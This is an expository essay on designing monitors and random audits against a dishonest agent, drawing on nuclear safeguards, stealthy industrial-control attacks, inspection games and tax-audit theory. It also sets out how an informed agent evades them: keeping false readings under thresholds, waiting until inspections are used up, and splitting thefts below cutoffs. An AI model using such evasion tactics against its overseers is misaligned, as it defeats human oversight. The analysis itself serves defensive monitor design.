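The separate monthly tests in the nuclear example give a false alarm about once every 234 months. If the operator keeps taking 0.5 kg a month, they raise the alarm after 60 months on average, when 30 kg is missing. A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 0.25 kg and a threshold of about 5.9 kg has the same average time between false alarms. According to a standard approximation, it raises the alarm after roughly 20 months, when about 10 kg is missing. If the operator takes 6 kg at once, this test will more often than not raise the alarm in the same month.

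The best allowance depends on how fast the operator steals. For a steady theft, it is half the amount taken each month, which is why 0.25 kg suits a theft of 0.5 kg a month. The overseer usually doesn't know the rate. A common remedy, described in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016), is to assume a general form for the data after a diversion begins and estimate the details as new readings arrive. An operator who takes less than the allowance each month can still go undetected for a very long time, because the running total tends to drift back to zero.

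### The most damage an undetected agent can do

The nuclear operator can't control the measurement errors, so every diversion carries some risk of an alarm. Some agents face no such risk, because they know the test and control the number that goes into it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) considers an industrial plant that compares each sensor reading with a prediction from a model of the physical process. An attacker who has taken over a sensor and knows the model and the alarm threshold can always keep the false readings close enough to the prediction to avoid an alarm.

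The detection rate is no use for comparing tests against this attacker, because it is zero for all of them. In an early trial, a cumulative test caught every attack that Urbina and colleagues launched, but none of those attacks had adapted to it. They therefore propose comparing tests on two other quantities:

- the most damage per unit of time that an attacker can do without ever causing an alarm
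- the average time between false alarms in normal operation.

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the damage but makes false alarms more frequent. Each test therefore has a curve showing how much undetected damage it allows at each false alarm rate. One test is better than another if it allows less damage at the same false alarm rate.

If a test checks each reading alone, an attacker can keep every reading wrong by nearly the full threshold indefinitely. A cumulative-sum test adds up the part of each error that exceeds a set allowance. Once that total is at the threshold, later readings can be wrong only by the allowance without raising an alarm. Urbina and colleagues found that cumulative tests allowed less damage than single-reading tests in a small water treatment plant, in data from a large US water facility and in a simulated power grid. In the simulation, the single-reading test did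 better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds. Most earlier research had used single-reading tests.

Better predictions reduce the damage too, because the alarm threshold can be set closer to normal readings. At the water facility, predicting each signal partly from a closely related one helped, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. An attacker who controls all the sensors and all the equipment can make every reading match its prediction while doing unlimited damage, and adding up the differences then detects nothing. A company that compares a buyer's orders with delivery records has the same problem if the buyer also writes the delivery records.

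How quickly an agent could do serious harm also matters. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a warning system based on how soon an undetected attack could damage a plant. It gives a low-level warning when damage could come within the time operators need to take precautions, and a high-level warning when there is time only for more drastic measures. An overseer could use the same approach to decide how often to check a total.

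### Adding up a clerk's payments

The firm with 10,000 payments a day can use this measure on its dishonest clerk. With only the $5,000 cutoff, the clerk can steal any amount without a review by splitting it into payments below the cutoff.

Suppose the firm has 100 clerks who share the work equally. Each then makes about 98 payments a day below the cutoff, worth $17,000 in total. If the numbers of payments vary randomly, this total has a standard deviation of about $3,000. The firm could investigate any clerk whose total passes $26,000, three standard deviations above the average. A clerk who knows this limit can steal about $9,000 on an average day, or $180,000 in 20 working days.

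The firm could also add up each clerk's payments over the last 20 working days. These totals average $340,000 with a standard deviation of about $13,400, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is about $380,000. Each check of the total is as likely to raise a false alarm as a daily check, but the clerk can steal only about $40,000 in 20 days. The firm should keep the daily limit too, because it stops the clerk from taking all $40,000 in one day. It should also base both limits on all its clerks' payments, since a clerk could otherwise raise his own limit by gradually spending more.

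A clerk willing to wait can still steal the full $60,000 in a little over 20 days. An alarm on the total also doesn't show which payments are false. The 20-day total covers about 1,960 payments, and checking all of them would take the firm's reviewers almost ten days even if they did nothing else.

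## Random inspection as a game between inspector and inspectee

A firm that can't check all of a clerk's 1,960 payments can check some of them at random. Random checks can select payments of any size, including those the clerk keeps below a cutoff. The firm must decide how often to check, and the right rate depends on how the clerk will respond to it. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, at first for arms control. Their models, called inspection games, involve an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule.

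### Checking tickets

Avenhaus starts with ticket checks on public transport. A passenger chooses whether to pay the fare, and the operator chooses whether to check that passenger. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.50. A passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine instead of the fare.

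| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | Operator +€1.50, passenger −€3 | Operator +€58.50, passenger −€60 |
| Operator doesn't check | Operator +€3, passenger −€3 | Both €0 |

No fixed choice is stable. If the operator never checks, nobody pays. Each check would then bring in €58.50, so the operator should check everyone. But if it checks everyone, everyone pays and each check loses €1.50, so the operator should stop checking.

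The game does have an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side could improve by changing its own alone, but both sides have to act at random. If the operator checks with probability p, travelling without a ticket costs 60p on average and paying costs €3. These are equal when p is 3/60, or 5%. If the operator checked less often, nobody would pay, and if it checked more often, everybody would. Similarly, if a share x of passengers cheat, a check brings in 60x on average and costs €1.50. These are equal when x is 1.50/60, or 2.5%. In general,

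probability of a check = fare / fine

probability of cheating = cost of a check / fine.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, because it must leave the other side with nothing to gain by changing. If the cost of a check doubles to €3, the operator still checks 5% of passengers, but the share who cheat rises to 5%. If fewer passengers cheated, checks would lose money and the operator would stop doing them. If the fare doubles instead, the operator has to check 10% of passengers, and the share who cheat stays at 2.5%.

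A fine of €120 would halve both rates. Cheating falls only because the operator keeps the fine, which makes checking worthwhile even when fewer people cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) cites a result by Tsebelis in which a heavier penalty reduces enforcement but leaves the crime rate unchanged. That can happen when the police gain nothing extra from catching someone who faces a longer sentence.

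In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. In equilibrium, fines cover the cost exactly, however many checks there are. Avenhaus found that Munich's actual figures roughly matched the formula for the frequency of checks. He suggested that the fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them, so the checks were not really random. The inspectors also took too little account of how often, when and how long different people travelled.

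The treasurer's measure also left out the fares that people pay because of the checks. In the example, the operator earns nothing if it never checks and €2.925 per passenger if it checks 5% of passengers. A firm would make the same mistake if it judged its reviewers only by the thefts they found.

### A fixed number of inspections

The ticket game treats each journey separately. Inspectors often have a fixed number of inspections over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them. Dresher (1962) studied this case for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. For example, an agreement might let an inspector examine a fixed number of the seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the problem to an inspectee who may break the rule several times, with a different reward each time.

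Suppose that n periods and m inspections remain, and that the inspectee intends k more violations, at most one per period. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period, and this ends the game. The next violation brings the inspectee a reward of r_k if it succeeds and a penalty of b·r_k if the inspector detects it. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The value of the game, v(n, m, k), is the inspector's expected result when both sides play as well as they can. In each period the inspector's result is one of the following:

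| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b·r_k, and the game ends |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r_k |

Three of these four entries contain the value of a shorter game, so we can start from the simplest games and work up. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspectee obeys throughout and the value is zero. If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates in every remaining period until it has carried out all k violations.

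Von Stengel also found a direct formula. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n, and define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·bᵐ + C(n, 1)·bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

The value of the game is then

v(n, m, k) = −[r_k·C(n−1, m) + r_(k−1)·C(n−2, m) + … + r_1·C(n−k, m)] / s(n, m),

and the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m).

Suppose there are ten periods, two inspections and one intended violation, and the reward and the penalty factor, b, are both 1. Then s(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, s(9, 1) is 1 + 9 = 10, and C(9, 2) is 36. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 10/56, or about 18%. The value of the game is −36/56, or about −0.64, so the inspectee can expect to gain about 0.64 of the reward.

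To check this, put the numbers into the table for the first period.

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −0.80 | +1 |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | −0.61 | −1 |

If the inspectee violates at once, the inspector's average result is 10/56 − 46/56 = −36/56. If the inspectee waits, the average is (10/56)(−0.80) + (46/56)(−0.61), which is also −36/56, so the inspectee does equally well either way.

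### Why the inspector should hold some inspections back

A simpler plan is to pick two of the ten periods at random, which gives each a 20% chance of an inspection. This is higher than 18%, but an inspectee who counts inspections can wait until the inspector has used both. There is an 80% chance that both inspections come before the last period, and the inspectee can then violate safely. Otherwise it does nothing. Its expected gain is 0.80 instead of 0.64.

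Von Stengel's plan prevents this by making late inspections more likely. If the inspector has one inspection for the ten periods, for instance, they should use it in the last period with probability 2/11 and in each of the others with probability 1/11.

Extra inspections reduce the inspectee's expected gain, but it stays above zero as long as there are fewer inspections than periods. The gain is 0.20 with five inspections and about 0.001 with nine.

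Instead of fixing the number of inspections, the inspector could inspect each period with a probability of 20%, regardless of what happened before. This still averages two inspections, but the inspectee can never know that no inspections remain. Its expected gain falls to 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is less than under the best plan with exactly two inspections. However, the workload varies, with about a 12% chance of four or more inspections. Von Stengel mentions a similar idea for treaties, which could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number.

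If a firm reviews a daily quota of 200 payments and a clerk can tell that the reviewers have finished by three o'clock, the clerk faces no risk of review for the rest of the afternoon.

### Violations the inspector has missed

Von Stengel proved that the inspector can choose p without knowing k, the number of violations the inspectee still intends. The formula for p contains the number of periods, the number of inspections and the penalty factor, but not k or the rewards. This makes the solution usable even though the recursion seems to require k, which no inspector knows because it depends on how many violations have already succeeded.

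The result holds for a single intended violation because nothing the inspector does will make any difference once the violation has succeeded, so the inspector may as well plan as if it were still to come. It also holds for several violations, but von Stengel looked for a similarly intuitive reason and didn't find one. In the ten-period example, an inspectee who violates as often as it can expects to gain 120/56, or about 2.14, instead of 0.64, but the inspector's best probability of inspecting in the first period is still 10/56.

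This depends on the penalty being proportional to the reward, and von Stengel proved that the result fails otherwise. When two periods and one inspection remain, the best probability of inspecting in the first of them is

1 / (2 + penalty / reward).

This probability is 33% if the penalty equals the reward. Suppose the next theft would complete the material for a bomb, so the reward is four times as large but the penalty is unchanged. The probability then rises to 44%, and the inspector needs to know how much the inspectee has already taken. Embezzlement can have the same problem, since a clerk may lose the same job for stealing $4,000 as for stealing $40,000.

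Holding inspections back also makes sense only if the inspectee can wait. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a polluter who can dump one truckload of toxic waste a day in the river or pay for legal disposal. The game continues after a detection. Suppose the polluter has 20 truckloads and 20 days, and legal disposal costs half as much as the penalty for dumping. An inspector with only one inspection should use it on the first day with probability one half. The polluter must pay to dispose of another load legally each day they don't dump, so waiting for the inspection to pass costs them money.

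### Announcing the inspection rate

In the ticket game, 2.5% of passengers cheat because the operator would stop checking if nobody did. The operator can avoid this by committing to a checking strategy in advance. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966) assumes that the inspector can announce the probability of a random inspection before the game begins. The inspectee has already promised to obey, so it can't openly threaten to break the promise in response. This arrangement is called inspector leadership. A roulette wheel or similar device then decides when to inspect, so that others can verify the odds.

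If the operator commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, travelling without a ticket costs more on average than the fare, so everyone who cares only about money pays. The operator no longer needs some passengers to cheat to make checking worthwhile, because it has given up the option to stop checking. It earns almost exactly what it did before, since the extra fares replace the lost fines.

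Leadership is more valuable when even a detected violation harms the inspector, as in arms control. Suppose that in the ten-period example the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector expects to lose 0.89 without an announcement and 0.64 with one, although the inspection probabilities are the same in both cases.

But a binding announcement can't make up for having too few inspections, because the inspectee obeys only while inspections remain. In the example, there is a 64% chance that the inspector uses both inspections before the last period, and the inspectee then violates.

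According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials often object to models in which a state that has ratified a treaty might break it. He replies that nobody can show that obeying is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. An employer could say the same to staff who resent random checks.

### The detection rate that deters

A binding announcement works only if the rate is high enough, and false alarms affect the rate needed. As before, G is the agent's gain, P is its penalty, α is the false alarm probability, and β is the non-detection probability. Let A be the harm a false alarm does to an honest agent, for example through delay or embarrassment.

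An agent who obeys expects to lose A·α. An agent who violates expects G·β − P·(1 − β). Obeying is at least as good when

1 − β ≥ (G + A·α) / (P + G).

If the agent loses nothing from false alarms, the chance of detection has to be at least G / (P + G), which is the condition from the first section in another form. With a gain G of 1 and a penalty P of 9, the minimum is 10%. The same formula applies to the ticket game. A cheat saves €3 if nobody checks and pays €57 more than the fare if somebody does, so the chance of a check has to be at least 3/60, or 5%.

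False alarms raise the required rate because they make obeying less attractive. If a false alarm lowers an honest agent's payoff by 2 and happens 20% of the time, the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 14%.

The inspector can't choose α and β separately, because the alarm threshold determines both. The inspector can lower the threshold until the agent has nothing to gain by violating. Avenhaus and Okada find this point by solving the condition above as an equation. Avenhaus and Zamir note that a slightly lower threshold makes obeying strictly better than violating. Lowering it much further would only produce more false alarms.

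Suppose that honest actions have an average score of 0 and dishonest ones an average of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the gain and the penalty are equal and false alarms cost the agent nothing, the inspector needs a 50% chance of detection. That requires a threshold of 1, which also flags 16% of honest actions. If a false alarm costs an honest agent half as much as the penalty, the threshold must drop to about 0.88, which flags 19% of honest actions.

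### Payoffs the inspector doesn't know

All these rates depend on what the agent stands to gain and lose, which an overseer can only estimate. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates finding the plan that best detects violations from finding out whether that plan deters them. The first requires only technical facts, such as the chance that an inspection detects a violation, while the second also requires both sides' payoffs. An overseer who can't estimate the payoffs can still choose the best available test, but won't know whether it will deter the agent.

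Underestimating the required detection rate is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose a firm thinks a clerk would gain $4,000 from an undetected theft and suffer a penalty equivalent to $36,000 if caught, so it sets the detection rate slightly above 10%. If the clerk sees the penalty as equivalent to only $18,000, the required rate is about 18%, and in the model the firm's reviews do not deter this clerk. If the firm had chosen 18% when 10% was enough, it would only have wasted some reviews.

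The models also assume that the agent calculates all this, which most people never do. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead model people who copy those who seem to be doing better. Violations then spread when breaking the rule has a higher average payoff than obeying it, and decline when the payoff is lower. The switch happens at the same detection rate as before. This makes the condition more believable for a large group such as fare dodgers, who can compare experiences, but a lone embezzler has nobody to copy and may misjudge the risk in either direction.

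### Keeping the announcement binding

When announced inspections succeed, the operator comes under pressure to abandon them. If every passenger pays, the inspectors collect no fines, and someone like Munich's treasurer will ask why the city employs them. If the operator then inspects less often without saying so and passengers notice, cheating will return.

An overseer can make it harder for itself to back out of its planned review rate, for example by publishing how many checks it carries out or by paying an outside firm in advance to do them. An agent that is told reviews are frequent but never sees or hears of one has little reason to believe the claim. Whether the overseer would do better to keep the rate secret is a separate question.

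### Reviewers who miss things

Von Stengel's inspector recognises every violation that an inspection covers. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead let an inspection detect a violation with probability λ, which raises the required inspection rate to

G / (λ·(P + G)).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the overseer has to inspect 10% of actions to deter the agent if reviewers recognise every violation, 20% if they recognise half and 50% if they recognise a fifth. If they recognise fewer than 10% of violations, even inspecting every action won't deter the agent.

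### Agents who don't mind the penalty

The required chance of detection approaches 100% as the penalty approaches zero. The table shows this for a gain of 1, assuming the agent loses nothing from false alarms. The last column uses the scores from the earlier example, which average 0 for honest actions and 1 for dishonest ones.

| Penalty | Required chance of detection | Honest actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
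| 9 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A high threshold that rarely flags honest people is enough when the penalty is nine times the gain, but when the penalty is a tenth of the gain, the overseer also has to flag most of the honest actions.

Suppose the clerk who steals $60,000 in fifteen payments of $4,000 loses all of it if a reviewer opens any one of the payments. If the clerk also fears a penalty equivalent to $540,000, counting lost earnings and prison, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter the theft. The firm can achieve that by randomly reviewing 0.7% of the payments below its cutoff, which is about 70 a day.

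If the clerk plans to leave the country and would lose only a final salary payment of $6,000, the required chance of detection is 91%. To reach it, the firm would have to review about 15% of the payments below the cutoff, or roughly 1,450 a day, but its reviewers can check only 200. Even if they spent all their time on these smaller payments, they would check only about 2% of them. If all fifteen payments went out before anyone could act on a discovery, those reviews would save an average of about $1,200 of the $60,000.

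## Fixed cutoffs compared with review probabilities that rise with size

If the firm with 10,000 payments a day gives each payment the same chance of review, 180 of its 200 daily reviews go to payments of $100. If it reviews only payments above $5,000, the clerk can steal smaller amounts without risk. The firm could instead raise the chance of review gradually with payment size.

Economists have debated a similar choice since the 1970s, mostly for loans and income tax. A borrower or taxpayer reports an amount, and a lender or tax authority decides whether to pay for an audit. People gain by reporting too little, so auditors focus on low reports. The firm focuses on large payments instead, but in both cases checking is worth most where a successful lie would gain most.

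### Loans and bankruptcy

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who can't see how much a firm's project has earned. The firm knows, and the investor can find out only through a costly audit. The two agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay after each result.

The firm must pay the same amount whenever there is no audit, because otherwise it would report whichever unaudited result required the smallest payment. It also needs a reason to accept an audit after a poor result, so its payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed amount. Townsend showed that the best such agreement has a cutoff. If the project earns less than the cutoff, the firm is always audited and pays less. Otherwise, it pays the fixed amount without an audit. An ordinary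 loan works much like this, with bankruptcy as the audit. So does an insurance policy with a deductible, since the insurer never investigates losses too small to claim for.

This result covers only rules under which a given report always leads to an audit or never does. Townsend also assumed that audits always reveal the truth. Later in the same paper, Townsend allowed random audits and gave an example in which they beat the cutoff.

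Suppose a project earns either $40,000 or $100,000. The firm owes $30,000 after the poor result and $60,000 after the good one, and an audit that exposes a lie leaves it with nothing. A firm that earned $100,000 keeps $40,000 if it tells the truth. If it claims to have earned $40,000, it keeps $70,000 without an audit and nothing with one. Lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches 3/7, or about 43%, because the firm would then keep an average of $40,000 by lying, the same as by telling the truth. Auditing every low claim would cost more than twice as much as auditing 43% of them, without making the firm any more honest.

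The saving depends on how much a liar can lose. Townsend noted that if the firm would find it unbearable to be left with nothing, the lender could reduce the chance of an audit almost to zero. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, likewise reports that early models of tax evasion implied that a truly efficient system would torture and hang cheats, since hardly anyone would then need to be audited. The Caltech economists therefore capped the tax and fines at a taxpayer's total income.

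### Fixed taxes and rising taxes

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared giving every tax return the same chance of an audit with auditing everyone who reports income below a cutoff and nobody else. They found that the cutoff does at least as well, and that it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports if taxes and fines are fixed sums.

A cutoff spares the authority from auditing people who report high incomes, but it also means the authority audits only people who have no reason to lie. Caltech's article explains that people with incomes above the cutoff can safely report any amount down to it, while people below it have to tell the truth because an audit is certain. The authority can't stop these audits, because people with higher incomes would then report even less.

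*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) considers a wider range of rules, in which the authority also chooses what people pay before and after an audit. In the efficient schemes, audits are random and become less likely as declared wealth rises, and people can receive a rebate after an audit. Border and Sobel assume that both sides care only about average amounts of money and that the authority never makes a net payment to anyone.

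*Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) gives formulas for this model. To apply them, suppose people have between $20,000 and $100,000, and the authority wants to collect $20,000 from each person plus half of anything they have above $20,000.

| Amount declared | Average payment | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
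| $80,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | 0% |

Someone with $40,000 hands over all of it in advance. One time in three, an audit confirms that this was everything, and the authority returns $30,000. The average net payment is therefore $30,000. Someone with $100,000 who declares $40,000 loses everything if there is an audit and $40,000 if there isn't. That averages $60,000, the same as an honest declaration would have cost.

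If equal numbers of people have each of these five amounts, the authority audits about 23% of them. Without randomness, it would have to audit everyone who declares less than $100,000, which is 80% of people, to collect the same amounts.

Kattwinkel and Preusser also show that a plain cutoff is efficient exactly when the authority takes everything people have up to a fixed amount and nothing beyond it, as a lender does with a debt. This condition seems to explain much of the apparent disagreement. A cutoff suits a fixed tax, which resembles a debt, while a tax that rises gradually with income calls for random audits. Random audits with rewards for honest reports are also optimal, in very general circumstances, for a government that wants to redistribute income or an insurer that checks claims.

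Rebates would be hard to introduce. According to Caltech, Border doubted that they would ever become law, partly because luck would decide which honest people got one. An employer could have similar trouble explaining why only some honest employees receive a bonus.

All these results also depend on the authority announcing its rule and keeping to it. Caltech describes a later model by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde in which the authority audits only when it expects to gain. In the simplest version, neither the number of audits nor the number of lies changes if more taxpayers become willing to cheat, which is the same kind of balance as in the ticket game.

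### Equalising what the clerk can steal

The payments example needs a separate calculation because the clerk can split a theft, while a taxpayer in these models files one return and can't replace it with fifteen smaller ones.

Suppose the firm reviews 2% of all its payments, choosing each one independently at random.

| How the clerk takes $60,000 | Chance of detection with a $5,000 cutoff | Chance of detection with 2% random review |
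|---|---|---|
| One payment of $60,000 | 100% | 2% |
| Fifteen payments of $4,000 | 0% | 26% |
| Sixty payments of $1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| 600 payments of $100 | 0% | over 99.9% |

Random review penalises splitting, because each extra payment gives the reviewers another chance to catch the theft. But it is far too lenient with large payments. The clerk can take the whole $60,000 at once and succeed 98% of the time.

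A better schedule would give the clerk no reason to prefer one size to another. The derivation below is original to this example and doesn't come from the audit literature.

Suppose the clerk keeps making payments of size x until a reviewer opens one. The firm recovers that payment and dismisses the clerk, but the earlier payments are gone. If each payment has a chance π of review, an average of (1 − π)/π payments get through first. The clerk's expected haul is therefore

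x(1 − π)/π.

With 2% random review, 49 payments get through on average, which gives the clerk $196,000 if each is $4,000. To make the expected haul the same amount, K, at every size, set x(1 − π)/π = K. Solving for π gives

π(x) = x / (x + K).

The number of reviews the firm can do determines K. On an average day, this schedule selects

9,000 · 100/(100 + K) + 800 · 1,000/(1,000 + K) + 200 · 10,000/(10,000 + K)

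honest payments. That comes to 200 when K is about $14,050.

| Size of payment | Chance of review | Honest payments reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.7% | 64 |
| $1,000 | 6.6% | 53 |
| $4,000 | 22% | 0 |
| $10,000 | 42% | 83 |
| $60,000 | 81% | 0 |

No schedule with the same number of reviews can guarantee a lower expected haul. Holding the expected haul to K at every size x requires a review probability of at least x/(x + K), and a lower K would need more than 200 reviews.

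The firm makes no honest payments of $4,000, so it should review every payment of that size, but the clerk could still hide among the payments of $100, $1,000 or $10,000 and expect to get $14,050. In a firm with honest payments of every size, reviewing all those of $4,000 would use up reviews that it needs for other payments.

The earlier condition for deterrence leads to the same schedule. For a stolen payment of x and a penalty of P, the condition is 1 − π < P/(P + x). Under this schedule, it holds at every payment size as long as P is greater than K, so a clerk who would lose more than $14,050 if caught has no reason to steal.

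If the clerk fears a penalty of $540,000, the firm can set K just below that figure, which takes only about seven reviews a day. If the clerk would lose only $6,000, the firm needs about 390 reviews a day, almost twice what it can do. It can still limit the expected haul to $14,050, because that limit doesn't depend on the clerk fearing a penalty.

Random review also lets the firm estimate how many small payments are stolen. If reviewers find two stolen payments of $100 in a month, and each $100 payment had a 0.7% chance of review, the firm can estimate that about 280 were stolen. The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases, but reviewing only payments above a cutoff would give no estimate for the small ones. The US tax authority used random audits similarly in the 1980s. According to Caltech, it carried out 50,000 every two or three years and used the results to build the score that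 selected other returns for audit.

### Sampling dollars instead of payments

Auditors use a similar method called monetary-unit sampling, which gives each dollar in the accounts, instead of each entry, an equal chance of selection. To select 200 payments from the firm's daily $3.7 million, an auditor could list the payments with a running total, count off every 18,500th dollar from a random starting point, and select the payments those dollars fall in. A payment of x dollars has an x/18,500 chance of selection, and any payment of $18,500 or more is certain to be selected.

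The table compares the clerk's expected haul under the three random rules, each with 200 reviews a day.

| Size of each stolen payment | 2% of all payments | Monetary-unit sampling | Equal-haul schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,900 | $18,400 | $14,050 |
| $1,000 | $49,000 | $17,500 | $14,050 |
| $4,000 | $196,000 | $14,500 | $14,050 |
| $10,000 | $490,000 | $8,500 | $14,050 |

Monetary-unit sampling checks large payments more heavily and small ones more lightly, so a clerk who knows about it will steal in small amounts. Even so, it performs almost as well as the equal-haul schedule, and a firm that already uses it for its accounts could easily apply it to payments.

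Auditors use the method mainly to estimate how much a set of accounts is overstated. It is weaker against understatement, because an entry recorded at a tenth of its true value has only a tenth of the chance of selection it should have. Any schedule based on size has this weakness. The firm should therefore take the amounts from its bank rather than from a form that the clerk fills in.

The equal-haul schedule has a weak point when an agent needs a fixed total and has no use for less. If the clerk needs the full $60,000, perhaps to repay a debt, he is more likely to get it with a single payment, which gets through 19% of the time, than with fifteen payments of $4,000, which all get through only 2% of the time.

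The firm can remove this difference by selecting dollars independently at random instead of at fixed intervals. The chance that a payment of x dollars escapes review is then e^(−x/J), where J is the average number of dollars between selections. Fifteen payments of $4,000 are exactly as likely to all escape as one payment of $60,000, because multiplying the probabilities adds the exponents. With 200 reviews a day, J is about $15,800, and the clerk has about a 2% chance of getting the full $60,000, however many payments it is split into.

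A clerk who keeps stealing can expect to take at most $15,800 under this rule, compared with $14,050 under the equal-haul schedule. That is a small increase given that the rule reduces the chance of a complete $60,000 theft from 19% to 2%. A firm that doesn't know which kind of clerk it faces would probably do better to select dollars independently.

### If detection is slow or reviewers miss things

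The expected haul of $14,050 depends on the scheme ending once the firm discovers one stolen payment. If the clerk instead submits all fifteen payments within a minute, and the firm holds only those it selects for review, the firm saves 22% of the money on average, or about $13,300, and the clerk gets the other $46,700. The firm could prevent this by holding all of a clerk's recent payments whenever it selects one of them, but this would delay many honest payments.

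Accomplices weaken the limit too. If three clerks steal independently and catching one doesn't expose the others, each can expect $14,050.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise a stolen payment. If they recognise only half, a $4,000 payment has an 11% chance of exposing the clerk instead of 22%, and the expected haul rises to about $32,000. If λ is the probability that a reviewer recognises the theft, the haul is

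K/λ + x(1 − λ)/λ.

The second term grows with x, so the clerk now does better with large payments. The haul is about $28,200 for payments of $100 and $38,100 for payments of $10,000. By moving some reviews from small payments to large ones, the firm can reduce the highest haul to about $32,000. But a clerk that tries to take $60,000 in one payment will get past the reviewer half the time, even if the firm reviews every payment of that size.

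If reviewers got no better at recognising theft, the firm would need 400 reviews a day to bring the haul back down to $14,050. Training reviewers to recognise every theft would therefore help this firm as much as doubling the number of reviewers.

### When certain review is still right

The equal-haul schedule limits the average loss, which is the wrong aim if a single loss would be catastrophic. It gives a $1 million payment a 98.6% chance of review. If losing $1 million would ruin the firm, the firm shouldn't accept a 1.4% chance that such a payment goes unreviewed, especially since it makes so few payments of that size that reviewing them all would take almost no work.

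The firm can combine the two approaches by reviewing every payment above $10,000 and using the rising schedule for the rest. It makes no honest payments above $10,000, so the first rule adds no reviews of honest payments. If it also reviewed every payment of exactly $10,000, it would use up all 200 reviews and the clerk could again steal smaller amounts safely.

Size is also a poor guide when the harm grows faster than the amount. Deleting 1,000 customer records may be far more than ten times as harmful as deleting 100, because backups and staff can cope with small losses. The overseer can then put an estimate of the harm, H, in the schedule in place of x:

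π = H / (H + K).

Actions with very great harm would come so close to certain review that the overseer might as well review them all.

Reviewers' mistakes can also favour reviewing with certainty over reviewing at random. Random audits depend on penalties heavy enough to make up for the lies that nobody checks. *Imperfect Audits, Deterministic Incentive Regimes and Leverage* points out that even honest people prefer lighter penalties if an audit can wrongly accuse them. With lighter penalties, the overseer has to audit more often. In models of loans with such errors, the best contract often goes back to always auditing below a cutoff and never above it.

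When the number of audits is fixed, the best rule can combine a cutoff with random selection. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) studied an overseer who divides money among several agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much money as possible. Their solution uses a cutoff on what agents report and random audits aimed at particular reports. The overseer must also give some agents a different amount than it ideally would, to reduce their incentive to lie.

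The chance of review can also depend on time. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers who start with a low income and may later move permanently to a high one. In its solution, the tax authority does not audit a taxpayer at first, but begins random audits once the taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough. A firm could start with few checks on a new supplier's discount claims and increase them if the supplier is still claiming the discount years later.

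### Audits of different kinds of target

Many actions have no natural size. A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour's medical record moves no money. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, studied how an overseer should divide audits among such targets when an attacker knows the audit probabilities and chooses the most attractive target. The overseer also chooses a penalty, but severe penalties have a drawback because staff who work in fear may be less productive.

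Suppose the overseer can audit one of three records. An attacker who reads a record gains 10, 6 or 1, depending on the record, if it isn't audited, and loses f if it is. For a record with gain G and audit probability p, the attacker's expected result is (1 − p)G − pf. The table shows the audit probabilities that minimize the attacker's best expected result.

| Penalty | Audit chance, gain of 10 | Audit chance, gain of 6 | Audit chance, gain of 1 | Attacker's best result |
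|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 57.7% | 42.3% | 0% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 50.8% | 38.5% | 10.6% | −0.17 |

With no penalty or a penalty of 5, the overseer makes the two valuable records equally attractive to the attacker and doesn't audit the third, which is worth less to the attacker even with no risk of an audit. With a penalty of 10, all three records need some chance of an audit, and the attacker does better to leave them alone. A penalty of about 9.4 is enough for this, so a higher one would only add to the burden of punishment.

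Blocki and colleagues proved that the general solution also has this form, apart from some special cases. The attacker finds all targets that have any chance of being audited equally attractive, and the overseer never audits the others. The equal-haul schedule applies the same idea to payment sizes instead of targets.

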